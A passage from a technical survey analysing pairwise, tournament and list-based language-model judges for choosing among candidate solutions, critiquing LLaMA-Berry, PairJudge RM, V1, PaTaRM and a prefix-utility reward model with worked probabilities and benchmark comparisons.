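The pseudocode in the appendix differs from this description because it propagates losses as well as wins. If $i$ loses to $k$ and $k$ loses to $j$, it records a loss for $i$ against $j$, even where the judge's comparison gave the opposite result. Working through the procedure by hand for these four solutions shows that it ranks d first if they are numbered in the order a, b, c, d, but restores the true order if they are numbered b, c, d, a.

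A mistaken comparison does less damage when the two solutions are close in rank. Reversing the result between a and b only swaps them, while reversing the result between the third and seventh of ten solutions ties all five from third to seventh. Mistakes are presumably also most common between solutions of similar rank. In mathematics, though, the important comparisons are between correct and wrong solutions. With eight of each, there are 64 such comparisons, and a judge with an independent 95 per cent chance of getting each one right has only about a 4 per cent chance of getting them all right. After the closure, any wrong solution that beats a correct one ranks above it or ties with it. In a plain Borda count, the same mistake moves one win from the correct solution to the wrong one.

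Zhang, Wu and colleagues prove that their quantiles converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons per pair grows. The proof treats repeated comparisons as independent and assumes that the judge is more likely than not to be right on every pair. If its chance of being right is at least $0.5+m$, then getting all comparisons among $n$ solutions right with probability $1-\delta$ takes at most

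$$T = \frac{1}{2m^2}\ln\frac{n(n-1)}{\delta}$$

comparisons per pair. For 16 solutions, an 80 per cent accurate judge and 95 per cent confidence, that is 48 comparisons per pair, or 5,760 in all. But the method takes one probability for each ordered pair from the judge's output, and asking again would return the same number. A judge that wrongly prefers d to a will do so every time. The guarantee also owes nothing to the closure, which changes nothing once every comparison is right.

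### How often comparisons form cycles

If three answers were compared in pairs by coin flip, the results would form a cycle a quarter of the time. Language-model judges do better, but *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) still found cycle rates of 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o, 12.2 per cent for Llama-4 and 15.3 per cent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to open questions. Sixteen solutions contain 560 groups of three, so even the lowest of these rates would mean about 26 cycles.

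Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, came closer to measuring the effect of a closure. They looked for the groups that a closure would merge, which are groups of three or more answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other. With Qwen2.5-Max as the judge, 68 per cent of answers belonged to such a group. They used open-ended tasks, which often have no correct ranking, and counted a pair as tied when the judge's preference changed with the order of the two answers. Mathematical solutions should give fewer cycles, but nobody seems to have published the rate for LLaMA-Berry's judge.

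*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies position bias, a preference for answers in a particular position, as a key cause of cycles. For stronger judges, comparing each pair in both orders reduced cycles more than choosing the order at random.

Yu and colleagues also rank the answers within each merged group by their original number of wins, which would repair the four-solution example by again putting a and b ahead of c and d. They used this rule to remove inconsistent examples from a judge's training data, and the share of answers in merged groups fell from 64.3 to 50.5 per cent. There are many other ways to combine comparisons, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) compares five of them with human rankings.

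### A local score with two readings

The value of a solution also includes a local part, which the paper calls a win rate against the solution's children. For a solution $v$ with $k$ children $u_1, \dots, u_k$, it is

$$Q_l(v) = \frac{C[u_1,v] + C[u_2,v] + \dots + C[u_k,v]}{k}.$$

LLaMA-Berry defines $C[u,v]=1$ to mean that $u$ beats $v$, so the printed formula gives the share of children that beat their parent, which is the parent's loss rate. A win rate would use $C[v,u]$. The indices are probably the wrong way round, because the surrounding text describes a solution's local advantages. The printed version could still be useful, since it measures how often rewriting has improved a solution. A new solution has no children, so both versions divide zero by zero. Elsewhere, Zhang, Wu and colleagues say that the local part comes from comparisons with adjacent nodes. If these include the parent,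 a new solution does have a local score.

The total value is a weighted average of the two parts. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.9, but the paper attaches it to the global quantile in one formula and to the local score in another. Take a solution that ranks second of four and is better than both of its children. Its global quantile is 0.67, and its total value depends heavily on the reading:

| Weight of 0.9 on | Local score as a win rate | Local score as printed |
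|---|---|---|
| Global quantile | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Local score | 0.97 | 0.07 |

After each new solution $s'$, the search updates its parent $s$ by

$$Q(s) \leftarrow 0.9\,Q(s) + 0.1\,Q(s').$$

This is how the search identifies solutions worth rewriting, but their values change slowly. A parent with a value of 0 would reach only 0.19 even if both of its children had a value of 1.

### Standing in the pool

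The global quantile measures how a solution ranks among those the search has generated so far. Second place scores 0.67 in a pool of four and 0.89 in a pool of ten, so a solution's score can rise by 0.22 without any change in its quality if the search adds six worse ones. The top-ranked solution always scores 1, even if every solution in the pool is wrong.

The value therefore can't show when a problem is solved or hopeless, and the search runs for a fixed number of rollouts (here, rounds of critique and rewriting). It also doesn't show how close two solutions are in quality. The judge's probabilities contain some of that information, since 0.51 suggests a close call and 0.99 a clear one, but the cut-off at 0.5 turns both into a win. The method uses the probabilities again only to break ties, and then it considers only which of the two is larger.

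Quantiles make it easier to use the same exploration constant across problems, because they always spread evenly from 0 to 1. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that absolute scores are volatile when solutions differ only slightly, and that each problem has its own distribution of scores. A constant that suits one problem may therefore be wrong for another. Schmöcker and colleagues recommend a constant of twice the standard deviation of the values, which for quantiles is between 0.6 and 0.75 in pools of 4 to 16 solutions. The constant in LLaMA-Berry is about twice as large, so its search explores more widely than they recommend.

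The quantiles also depend on when the search calculates them. The pseudocode computes a value for each new solution but has no step that revises the older ones, apart from the small update to the parent. If every new solution is better than all the earlier ones, each enters in first place with a quantile of 1. Unless the older values are revised, they don't distinguish the latest solution from the earlier, weaker ones. Recalculating all the quantiles after every rollout would fix this. A solution's value could then fall when the search finds a better one in a distant branch, but all the values would be based on the same pool of solutions.

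Comparing every pair in a pool also takes many model calls. A pool of 16 needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Joppen and Fürnkranz's ordinal tree search avoids these calls by comparing each new result with stored results from the other actions, but it needs results that already lie on an ordered scale. LLaMA-Berry ran its policy on 16 A100 GPUs and its judge on four more, and completed 16 rollouts on each of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems in 85 minutes, an average of 3.87 seconds per problem.

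### What counts as solved

The table shows reported accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent. The last three rows use 16 samples or rollouts per problem.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 76.6 | 46.2 | 6.7 |
| One critique and rewrite | 84.4 | 55.4 | 10.0 |
| Majority vote | 88.9 | 48.2 | 10.0 |
| Tree search with self-evaluation | 81.4 | 36.4 | 6.7 |
| Tree search with the trained judge | 96.1 | 76.6 | 26.7 |

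On AIME 2024, search with the trained judge solved 8 of 30 problems, compared with 2 for search with self-evaluation and 2 for the model answering with a single solution. However, both search results use rm@16, a much more generous metric than ordinary accuracy.

An appendix defines rm@k through pass@k, a standard measure of whether any of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model writes $n$ solutions and $c$ of them are right, pass@k is

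$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

the chance that a random choice of $k$ includes a right one. The appendix gives rm@k the same definition, except that it first sorts the solutions by reward. A problem thus counts as solved if any of the $k$ highest-ranked solutions is right. After 16 rollouts the pool holds only 16 solutions, or 17 with the first attempt, so rm@16 covers all or nearly all of them. By this definition, a right answer in sixteenth place counts as much as one in first place. The metric measures whether the search ever found the right answer, and the ranking affects it almost entirely through the choice of which solutions to rewrite.

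The effect is clearest on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four choices each. The reported score is 77.3 per cent with 8 rollouts and 92.4 per cent with 16. Eight random guesses would include the right choice 90 per cent of the time, and 16 would include it 99 per cent of the time. Majority voting over eight rollouts, which produces a single answer, scored 39.4 per cent.

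Lucky guesses can't explain the AIME result, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. But the researchers count a problem as solved if any of LLaMA-Berry's 16 attempts is right, and compare the result with models that had one attempt. They conclude that LLaMA-Berry beat every commercial model except OpenAI's o1 series. The conference version of April 2025 still describes the system as superior to existing closed-source methods. A fair test would score the other models on 16 attempts in the same way. The paper doesn't report that score even for Llama with plain repeated sampling, so it is unclear how much the search adds.

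### The judge against self-evaluation

With self-evaluation in place of the trained judge, the same kind of search scored 14.7 points lower on GSM8K and 40.2 points lower on MATH500. These differences don't show that comparisons guide a search better than absolute scores, because the judge was trained on 7.8 million labelled examples and the self-evaluating policy had no training for the task. One could isolate the effect of the format by training the same Gemma model on the same solutions to give each an absolute score, then running the same search with it. The ablations also leave the aggregation method unchanged, so they don't show whether the closure improves on a plain Borda count.

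The self-evaluation scores are hard to reconcile with the definition of rm@16. By that definition, the search found a right answer among its 16 rollouts for only 36.4 per cent of MATH500 problems, although a single ordinary solution is right for 46.2 per cent. The score was slightly higher with 8 rollouts, at 37.2 per cent. The researchers may have scored this baseline by its top-ranked solution, or its rewritten solutions may have been very similar and started from unusually poor first attempts. If the two rows use different metrics, the gap between them means little.

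Majority voting gives a sounder comparison because it returns one answer per problem whatever the method. In separate experiments with the older Llama-3-8B, voting over eight search rollouts scored 86.4 per cent on GSM8K and 35.2 on MATH500, compared with 84.7 and 33.8 for voting over 128 independent samples. On GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, the independent samples scored slightly higher, at 31.2 against 30.2. A rollout takes more computation than a sample because it includes a critique, a rewrite and comparisons with the rest of the pool, but probably not 16 times as much. Critique and rewriting under the judge's guidance therefore seem to produce a better pool of solutions. Voting doesn't use the ranking of the solutions, so these results don't show how well the judge would pick a single winner.

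## Tournaments and list judgements for choosing among finished solutions

LLaMA-Berry compares every pair of solutions because its search needs a value for each one. Best-of-N only needs a winner, which a knockout tournament can find with far fewer comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (2024) used such a tournament for general instructions, with the model judging its own answers. *PairJudge RM* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to mathematics with a specially trained judge.

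### A judge that marks two solutions at once

PairJudge RM, originally called Pairwise RM, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It reads a problem and two solutions, checks both in writing, and marks each one correct or incorrect. These verdicts are absolute rather than a preference between the two, although each is made with both solutions in the input.

To create training data, Liu, Yao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to generate 24 solutions to each of 426,000 problems with known answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash then compared the solutions in 343,000 knockout tournaments, so that the training pairs would resemble those the trained judge would compare. It judged both solutions correctly in 1.3 million of its 2.2 million comparisons. The researchers kept 432,000 of these correct comparisons that also followed the required format, and fine-tuned Qwen to reproduce the written judgements.

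At test time, the tournament pairs only solutions with different final answers. If the judge accepts one solution and rejects the other, the accepted one advances. If it accepts both, one advances at random, and if it rejects both, both are eliminated. The tournament ends when one solution is left or all remaining solutions have the same final answer.

The table shows best-of-64 accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, for solutions from three policies.

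| Selection method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 42.0 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| EurusRM-7B, outcome scores | 53.4 | 77.4 | 67.6 |
| RLHFlow-8B, process scores | 56.0 | 76.5 | 66.0 |
| Pair-Preference-8B, reads pairs | 49.0 | 75.6 | 60.2 |
| Majority vote | 58.8 | 78.0 | 73.6 |
| PairJudge RM | 65.6 | 80.4 | 77.4 |

Averaged over 16, 32 and 64 samples, PairJudge RM reached 73.0 per cent on MATH500, against 66.3 for the best absolute-score model. On the harder Olympiad Bench, the averages were 33.9 and 30.0. But the absolute-score models give their scores without writing out a check, so the gap combines the effects of comparing solutions and of reasoning before the verdict. Comparison alone is evidently not enough to beat absolute scoring, since Pair-Preference-8B also reads two solutions at a time but writes no reasoning, and it had the lowest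 MATH500 average.

A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the format. Liu, Yao and colleagues trained a pairwise judge and a critic that checks one solution at a time. Both wrote out their reasoning, and both were trained on the same solutions with the same budget. The pairwise judge was right 70.4 per cent of the time on MATH and 64.2 per cent on Olympiad Bench, compared with 67.7 and 56.9 per cent for the critic. The pairwise judge also did better at best-of-N. It had information the critic lacked, because two solutions with different answers can't both be right.

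The tournament also works partly as a majority vote, because a solution with no available opponent stays in the pool, which protects the most common answer. If 40 solutions gave one answer and 24 gave another, a judge that accepted everything would decide each match by chance, but the more common answer would still win about 98 per cent of the time. The fairest baseline is therefore majority voting, which averaged 69.4 per cent on MATH500 and 32.8 per cent on Olympiad Bench. PairJudge RM beat it on average by 3.6 points on MATH500 and 1.1 points on Olympiad Bench, where majority voting won in two of the nine settings.

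The vote probably doesn't fully explain PairJudge RM's advantage. On MATH500 problems where more than half of the solutions were wrong, PairJudge RM beat two absolute-score models by a relative 40 to 60 per cent. Voting is least reliable on such problems, although the right answer can still be the most common one.

### What 63 comparisons can do

Comparing all pairs of 64 solutions takes $64\times 63/2=2{,}016$ comparisons. An ordinary knockout takes 63, because each match eliminates one solution. The sequential scan described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also takes 63. It shuffles the solutions, compares the first two, and then compares each winner with the next solution in line. A knockout can run the matches of a round in parallel and finishes in six rounds, whereas the scan must run its comparisons one at a time. Either method requires 126 solution readings, about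 twice as many as absolute scoring.

Suppose exactly one of the 64 solutions is correct and the judge picks it over a wrong one 90 per cent of the time, independently in each match. The correct solution must win six matches to win the knockout, which happens with probability $0.9^6$, or 53 per cent. If the judge is right only 70 per cent of the time, the probability is 12 per cent.

In the scan, the correct solution's chance of winning depends on where it starts. It wins 90 per cent of the time if it is last in line, because it plays only one match, but if it is first it has to win all 63, which happens about once in 760 scans. Averaged over all starting positions, it wins 14 per cent of the time.

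Several correct solutions help the knockout much more than the scan. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute*, follow the share of correct solutions from round to round. Let $p_i$ be the chance that a solution still in play after round $i$ is correct, and $q$ the judge's accuracy. The winner of the next match is correct if both players are, or if one is and the judge picks it:

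$$p_{i+1}=p_i^2+2p_i(1-p_i)q=p_i+(2q-1)\,p_i(1-p_i).$$

If each of the 64 solutions has a 10 per cent chance of being correct and $q$ is 0.9, the chance that a surviving solution is correct rises to 17, 29, 45, 65, 83 and 94 per cent over six rounds. With $q=0.6$, it reaches only 26 per cent. But as long as $q$ stays above one half, we can bring the chance as close to 1 as we like by starting with a larger pool and running more rounds.

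A scan has a ceiling instead. At each step, a correct leader loses its place with probability $(1-p)(1-q)$, and a wrong leader gives way to a correct challenger with probability $pq$, where $p$ is the chance that a new solution is correct. In a long scan, these changes balance when the leader is correct with probability

$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

For $p=0.1$ and $q=0.9$ this is exactly one half, no matter how many solutions the scan covers. The value depends on the judge's errors and the policy's success rate, as does the false-positive ceiling for binary scores.

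The table compares the designs for 64 solutions and a judge that is 90 per cent accurate, assuming that when two wrong solutions are compared, either is equally likely to win.

| Design | Comparisons | Success with exactly one correct | Success with each 10% likely to be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 63 | 14% | 50% |
| Knockout | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| Knockout, best of three judgements | 189 | 84% | 99% |
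| Knockout, best of five judgements | 315 | 95% | over 99% |
| All pairs, most wins | 2,016 | over 99% | over 99% |

Repeating each match in a knockout a few times gets most of the benefit of comparing all pairs, with a fraction of the compute. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) combines a knockout with a majority vote over repeated judgements.

PairJudge RM pairs only solutions with different answers, so a lone correct solution's chance of winning depends on how many of the wrong solutions share an answer. If the 63 wrong solutions all have different answers, the correct one plays the usual six matches and has a 53 per cent chance. If they all share one answer, it is their only possible opponent and must beat all 63 in turn, which lowers its chance to about 0.1 per cent.

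### Mistakes that don't go away

These calculations assume that the judge's errors are independent across matches. As with LLaMA-Berry's judge, however, the judge may repeat a mistake when asked again, and in a knockout one such mistake is enough to eliminate a correct solution.

Chen and colleagues give a bound that makes the assumption explicit. If the policy writes a correct solution with probability $p$, the tournament starts with $N$ solutions, and each match is a majority vote over $K$ independent judgements of accuracy $q$, the chance of failure is at most

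$$(1-p)^N+\lceil\log_2 N\rceil\,e^{-2K(q-0.5)^2}.$$

The first term covers the case where no solution is correct, and the second covers mistaken matches. But $q$ must exceed one half for every pairing of a correct and a wrong solution on the problem at hand, which an average accuracy of 90 per cent over many problems doesn't guarantee.

They also propose a league, in which each solution plays $K$ random opponents and the one with the highest average win rate is chosen. A correct solution can then lose to one persuasive rival and still win overall. The league works only if some correct solutions have higher average win rates than every wrong one, and this condition can fail even when the knockout's condition holds. Suppose 10 per cent of solutions are correct and beat any wrong one 60 per cent of the time. Another 10 per cent are wrong but polished, and always beat the remaining 80 per cent,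 which are wrong and clumsy. The correct solutions have an average win rate of 0.59 and the polished wrong ones 0.89. The league chooses a wrong solution, while a knockout with enough repeated judgements would probably choose a correct one.

### The order of the two solutions

Position bias can decide individual matches as well as cause cycles, so *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) collected its tournament results both with and without a correction for order.

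Suppose a judge picks the correct solution 95 per cent of the time when it comes first and 75 per cent when it comes second. Judging both orders and settling disagreements by coin flip gives 85 per cent accuracy, the average of the two. But judging both orders also identifies the pairs where the judgements disagree, so the system can spend more computation on those pairs instead of flipping a coin. If the errors are independent, the two judgements agree 72.5 per cent of the time, and 98 per cent of those agreements are right.

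Position bias matters more in a scan that always shows the current leader first, as the procedure in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* does. Shuffling the solutions beforehand doesn't remove this bias. If 10 per cent of solutions are correct, a long scan with the judge just described ends on a correct one 63 per cent of the time. A judge with the opposite bias, 75 per cent accurate when the correct solution comes first and 95 per cent when it comes second, ends on a correct one only 30 per cent of the time. Both judges are 85 per cent accurate on average, but the first does better here because it favours the leader and most challengers are wrong.

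### Cycles and how to repair them

Even a judge without position bias can produce cycles. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found at least one cycle in 5.0 per cent of sets of four answers from the benchmark RewardBench 2 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and in 8.2 per cent with DeepSeek-V3.2. Deciding each comparison by coin flip would produce a cycle in 62.5 per cent of sets. *Close and Sort* (2026) matched competitors by ability and found three-way cycles in 34.7 per cent of 3,600 sets of language-model judgements. Closely matched competitors should produce more cycles, and so should larger sets.

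A low cycle rate doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues varied the instructions to one judge, the most accurate version (85.7 per cent) had the most cycles (6.7 per cent), and the least accurate (76.8 per cent) had the fewest (2.3 per cent). The more cautious instructions led to more ties, which left fewer wins to form cycles.

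For best-of-N, a cycle among wrong solutions is harmless if a correct one beats them all. But if the best solution is part of a cycle, the winner can depend on how the bracket is drawn. The guarantee for the knockout algorithm in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C with a probability at least as high as either of the other two, which rules out such cycles.

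Graph methods are designed to repair the cycles after the judge has compared all pairs. LLaMA-Berry's Enhanced Borda Count adds wins that follow from chains of other wins, whereas the method of Liu, Zhang and colleagues removes comparisons. The second method builds an order by placing unbeaten candidates at the front and winless ones at the back. If no candidate is unbeaten or winless, it takes the one with the highest wins minus losses. It then discards every comparison that contradicts the order and scores each candidate by its wins minus losses in the remaining comparisons.

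In the example of four solutions from the previous section, the true order is a, b, c, d and the judge makes one mistake, ranking d above a. Every cycle includes that comparison, so removing it restores the true order. The approximate method can miss this order, since a and b start with equal surpluses. If it takes a first, it removes only the mistake. If it takes b first, it discards two comparisons and ranks b first.

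Rank Centrality uses all the comparisons. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) describes how it turns them into a random walk and ranks candidates by how often the walk visits them, as PageRank ranks web pages. The walk moves from each candidate towards those that beat it, so a win over a strong opponent counts for more. In the example, the walk spends 40 per cent of its time at a, 30 at b, 10 at c and 20 at d in the long run. This gives the right winner but puts d above c, because d's one win was over the best solution.

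Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the repairs as rewards for training a language model, not for choosing solutions. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the trained model scored 51.6 with plain win rates, 49.9 with Rank Centrality and 52.9 with their method. The 1.3-point improvement over plain win rates is small, given a standard deviation across runs of about one point. Their method also assumes that cycles come from random mistakes. If the judge consistently prefers a wrong solution to every correct one, the comparisons may contain no cycle for the method to remove.

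### Reading the whole list

A judge can also read all the candidates at once. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to do this. The model takes a written principle, a prompt and a list of responses, reasons about them, then scores and ranks the responses. The training reward penalises a reversed pair more heavily when the true scores are further apart. If three responses have true scores of 5, 2 and 1, swapping the first two is penalised more than swapping the last two.

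Judging a list takes one call for any number of candidates. Comparing every pair takes calls and tokens that grow with the square of the number of candidates, and Yu, Zeng and colleagues contrast list judging with pairwise judging on this basis. In a knockout tournament, however, calls and tokens grow only in proportion to the number of candidates, as a list's tokens do. A list must also fit into the model's context all at once. Sixty-four solutions of 1,000 tokens each make an input 32 times as long as a single comparison, and the computation for attention in a standard transformer grows with the square of the input's length.

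The evidence for list judgements comes mostly from preference benchmarks. Yu, Zeng and colleagues built a benchmark of ranked lists to test how well responses follow a stated principle. RewardAnything, which was trained on ranked lists, ordered 81.9 per cent of the benchmark's pairs correctly. Training on the same lists converted into pairs reduced accuracy to 73.2 per cent, not much above the untrained Qwen model's 71.3 per cent. But the benchmark's lists came from the same kind of process as the training lists, which may favour list training. RewardAnything also scored 90.3 per cent on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, but these tests don't show how well it would choose among 64 attempts by one policy.

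Small untrained judges show no such advantage on mathematics. In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) prompted 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters to pick the best of four responses. This table gives their average accuracy in per cent.

| Judgement | All subjects | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One response at a time | 17.3 | 21.2 |
| Pairs | 19.7 | 17.5 |
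| Whole list | 21.0 | 19.1 |

A random choice would be right 25 per cent of the time, so all three formats did worse than chance. Two of the larger models scored below 4 per cent when they ranked the four mathematics responses as a list. That is so far below chance that the models probably often failed to give a usable answer within the 512-token limit. The scores therefore reflect both the ability to complete the task in each format and the quality of the judgements. Wang and colleagues also report severe position bias in the list judgements.

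### Single scores learned from pairs

*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of responses with a known winner to train a judge that reads one response, writes criteria suited to the task, and gives a score. The judge evaluates each response several times without seeing the other. Training rewards an evaluation of the winner if its score is above the loser's average score, and an evaluation of the loser if its score is below the winner's average.

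Suppose three evaluations score the winner 8, 7 and 6, and three score the loser 7, 6 and 5, giving averages of 7 and 6. Training rewards the winner's 8 and 7 but not its 6, and the loser's 6 and 5 but not its 7. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger one, so once the margin exceeds 2 points, widening it further adds no reward. Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, found that a Bradley–Terry-style reward pushed an image judge's scores towards the extremes because it had no such limit.

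Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with ordinary Bradley–Terry models trained on the same data and the same Qwen base models. They used each 8-billion-parameter judge to choose among eight responses and measured how often the chosen response beat one from GPT-4.1-nano. For responses from Qwen3-4B, the win rate was 20.0 per cent with PaTaRM, 14.7 with Bradley–Terry and 14.2 with a random choice. For responses from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, it was 59.9 per cent with both PaTaRM and Bradley–Terry. On reward-model benchmarks, PaTaRM scored lower than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench, 84.3 to 86.3, but higher on RM-Bench, 78.7 to 70.3. PaTaRM writes out its evaluation and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't, so again the two differ in more than output format.

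They also tested whether the judge, which had been trained only to score single responses, did better when it saw both candidates. When they gave it both responses from each RewardBench pair in one prompt, with no further training, accuracy rose from 84.3 to 87.0 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 87.2 to 89.7 per cent for the 14-billion-parameter one.

### Models that compare their own solutions

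A system can avoid a separate judge by having the policy compare its own solutions. In *V1* (2026), Singh, Li and colleagues show the policy two of its solutions and ask it to rate each from 1 to 10. The difference between the ratings determines how much the comparison counts:

$$w_{ij}=\max\!\left(\frac{|r_i-r_j|}{9},\,\tau\right).$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the ratings and $\tau$ is a small minimum weight. A solution's score is its weighted win rate, with a tie counting as half a win. A comparison rated 9 to 3 therefore counts six times as much as one rated 7 to 6, provided $\tau$ is below one ninth.

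The method first compares every solution with others a minimum number of times. It then repeatedly pairs solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament, without eliminating any after a single loss. With 16 solutions and 48 comparisons, this pairing rule scored 76.3 per cent on the 131 programming problems in LiveCodeBench-v6, against 72.5 per cent for random pairings, a difference of five problems.

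With 16 solutions per problem, the method beat absolute self-ratings on the same scale across programming and mathematics tests. On CodeContests, another programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 66.1 to 73.3 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B and from 39.4 to 46.1 per cent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Singh and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose among eight candidate fixes for each of 300 real software bugs. Gemini picked a working fix for 33.3 per cent of the bugs when it used the comparisons and 28.3 per cent when it used absolute ratings. Taking the first fix worked for 26.3 per cent.

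In those tests, the comparisons used up to three times as many judging calls as the absolute ratings. When each method had 64 calls in total, including those used to write solutions, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 45 per cent on programming with comparisons and 33 per cent with absolute ratings. The absolute method used 32 solutions, each rated once, and the pairwise method used 16 solutions and 48 comparisons. Each comparison involves reading two solutions, so the two methods may not use equal computation. But both generate 64 texts, and writing usually takes more computation than reading, so the difference may be small.

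So pairwise judging did clearly better with the same number of calls. Part of its advantage may come from judging each solution several times. The absolute method used its extra calls to rate more solutions, and the result doesn't show how it would have done with 16 solutions and an average of three ratings for each.

Singh and colleagues argue that absolute scores work poorly because their scale isn't comparable across contexts. This can't be the main problem in best-of-N, which only compares solutions to the same problem. Their examples suggest a simpler cause, which is that the model gives full marks to wrong solutions. On one problem, it gave 12 of its 16 solutions the full 10 points, although only four were correct, and the method chose one that was too slow to pass. On another, the only correct solution got 8 points and a wrong one got 10, but the correct solution won all its pairwise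 comparisons.

They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write and compare solutions at the same time. As a judge, the model rates solutions from 0 for wrong to 1 for correct. It earns a reward only for ratings within 0.2 of the true value, so that it can't collect rewards by rating everything in the middle of the scale. Every training pair includes at least one correct solution, because the model could otherwise learn to write empty solutions, which are easy to recognise as wrong.

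A model trained jointly to write and compare solutions scored 53.9 per cent on LiveCodeBench-v5, against 47.4 per cent for one trained jointly to write solutions and give them absolute ratings. Both were trained with eight generated texts per problem, and each chose among 16 of its own solutions in the format it had trained on. Learning to compare also improved the solutions themselves. Without selection, the model trained to compare scored 2.7 to 8.7 points higher on three programming benchmarks than one that used all eight texts for writing solutions.

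## Prefix gain, and what larger search budgets reveal

A search that prunes unfinished solutions (prefixes) has to identify which are worth continuing. Step labels are only an indirect guide, since a correct step may not be a promising one. In *From Correctness to Utility*, Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026) therefore train a reward model, the Prefix Utility Model (PUM), on how much a prefix raises a solver's chance of success, which they call the prefix's gain. In their experiments, one weaker reward model lost nearly half its accuracy as the search got larger.

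### Measuring what a prefix adds

Let $q_s(x,p)$ be the chance that solver $s$ reaches the right answer to problem $x$ when it continues from prefix $p$, and $q_s(x,\emptyset)$ its chance when it starts from scratch. The gain is

$$g_s(x,p) = q_s(x,p) - q_s(x,\emptyset).$$

If a solver succeeds 40 per cent of the time alone and 70 per cent with the prefix, the gain is 0.30. A misleading prefix has a negative gain.

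Zhou and colleagues had seven language models write 20,000 solutions to problems from the MATH training set. They cut each solution at six points, from 10 to 90 per cent of its length. The last cut comes before the final answer, so the reward model can't learn to judge a prefix by its answer. Six small "student" models, averaging 2 billion parameters, then each wrote eight continuations of every prefix. Zhou and colleagues estimate that this took about an eighteenth of the computation used for the Math-Shepherd labels.

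Some students gain more from prefixes than others, so the method normalises each student's gain by subtracting that student's mean gain $\mu_s$ over all training prefixes and dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma_s$. The prefix's utility label is the average of the six normalised gains.

PUM learns from 280,000 pairs of prefixes rather than from these labels directly. Both prefixes in a pair come from the same problem. Some pairs compare neighbouring cuts of one solution, and others compare prefixes from different solutions whose lengths differ by at most 5 per cent. If the labels differ by more than a margin, the prefix with the higher label wins, even if some students disagree. If they differ by less, the pair counts as a tie when the students mostly agree on its direction and is discarded when they don't. Only 3.7 per cent of candidate pairs were discarded.

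Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, with a target probability of 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie. The trained model, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, takes one prefix and returns one number, so a search can use that number like any absolute score.

### The baseline cancels

Zhou and colleagues contrast gain with value, the chance of success from a prefix. They argue that gain separates the usefulness of a prefix from the difficulty of the problem. But for one solver and one problem, the chance of success from scratch is constant, so subtracting it from each prefix's value doesn't change how the prefixes rank.

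Normalising doesn't alter this. For two prefixes of the same problem, the difference between a student's normalised gains is

$$\frac{g_s(x,p_i)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}-\frac{g_s(x,p_j)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s}=\frac{q_s(x,p_i)-q_s(x,p_j)}{\sigma_s}.$$

Both prefixes in a training pair come from the same problem, so the success rate from scratch cancels when their gains are compared, even after averaging over six students. Plain success rates divided by the same $\sigma_s$ would therefore produce exactly the same 280,000 labels. The success rate from scratch affects the labels only through $\sigma_s$, which is computed from gains on many problems and determines each student's weight.

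Gain and value can rank prefixes differently when the prefixes belong to different problems. A prefix that lifts an easy problem from 0.80 to 0.90 has the higher value, while one that lifts a hard problem from 0.10 to 0.40 has the higher gain. PUM never trains on such a pair, and the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a free constant for each problem. PUM is therefore a value model, and something other than gain must explain its results.

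One possibility is the weighting of students, which can reverse a preference. Suppose a weak student has a success rate of 50 per cent from prefix A and 30 per cent from prefix B, while a strong student has 60 per cent from A and 90 per cent from B. B has the higher average success rate. But if the standard deviation of gains is 0.1 for the weak student and 0.3 for the strong one, dividing each student's difference by that student's standard deviation gives 2 in favour of A and 1 in favour of B, so A is preferred.

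The labels are also less noisy than usual. An average over 48 rollouts has a standard error of at most 0.07, compared with 0.18 for eight. Because the rollouts come from six solvers, the labels also depend less on any one solver. Zhou and colleagues found that results from students of similar ability agreed more on individual prefixes, which suggests that the best label depends partly on which model will continue the solution. PUM worked better with Llama-3.1-8B as the policy when they gave the weaker students more weight, and with Qwen2.5-32B when they gave the stronger students more weight.

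The choice of pairs may matter most. Beam search compares prefixes with different histories, and PUM was trained on such comparisons, matched for length so that it couldn't just favour longer prefixes. PQM's loss compares steps only within one solution. Zhou and colleagues trained PQM on the same pool of prefixes and treat its comparison with PUM as a test of value against gain. But the two models differ in their labels, pairs and loss, and by the algebra above, the subtraction is the one difference that can hardly matter.

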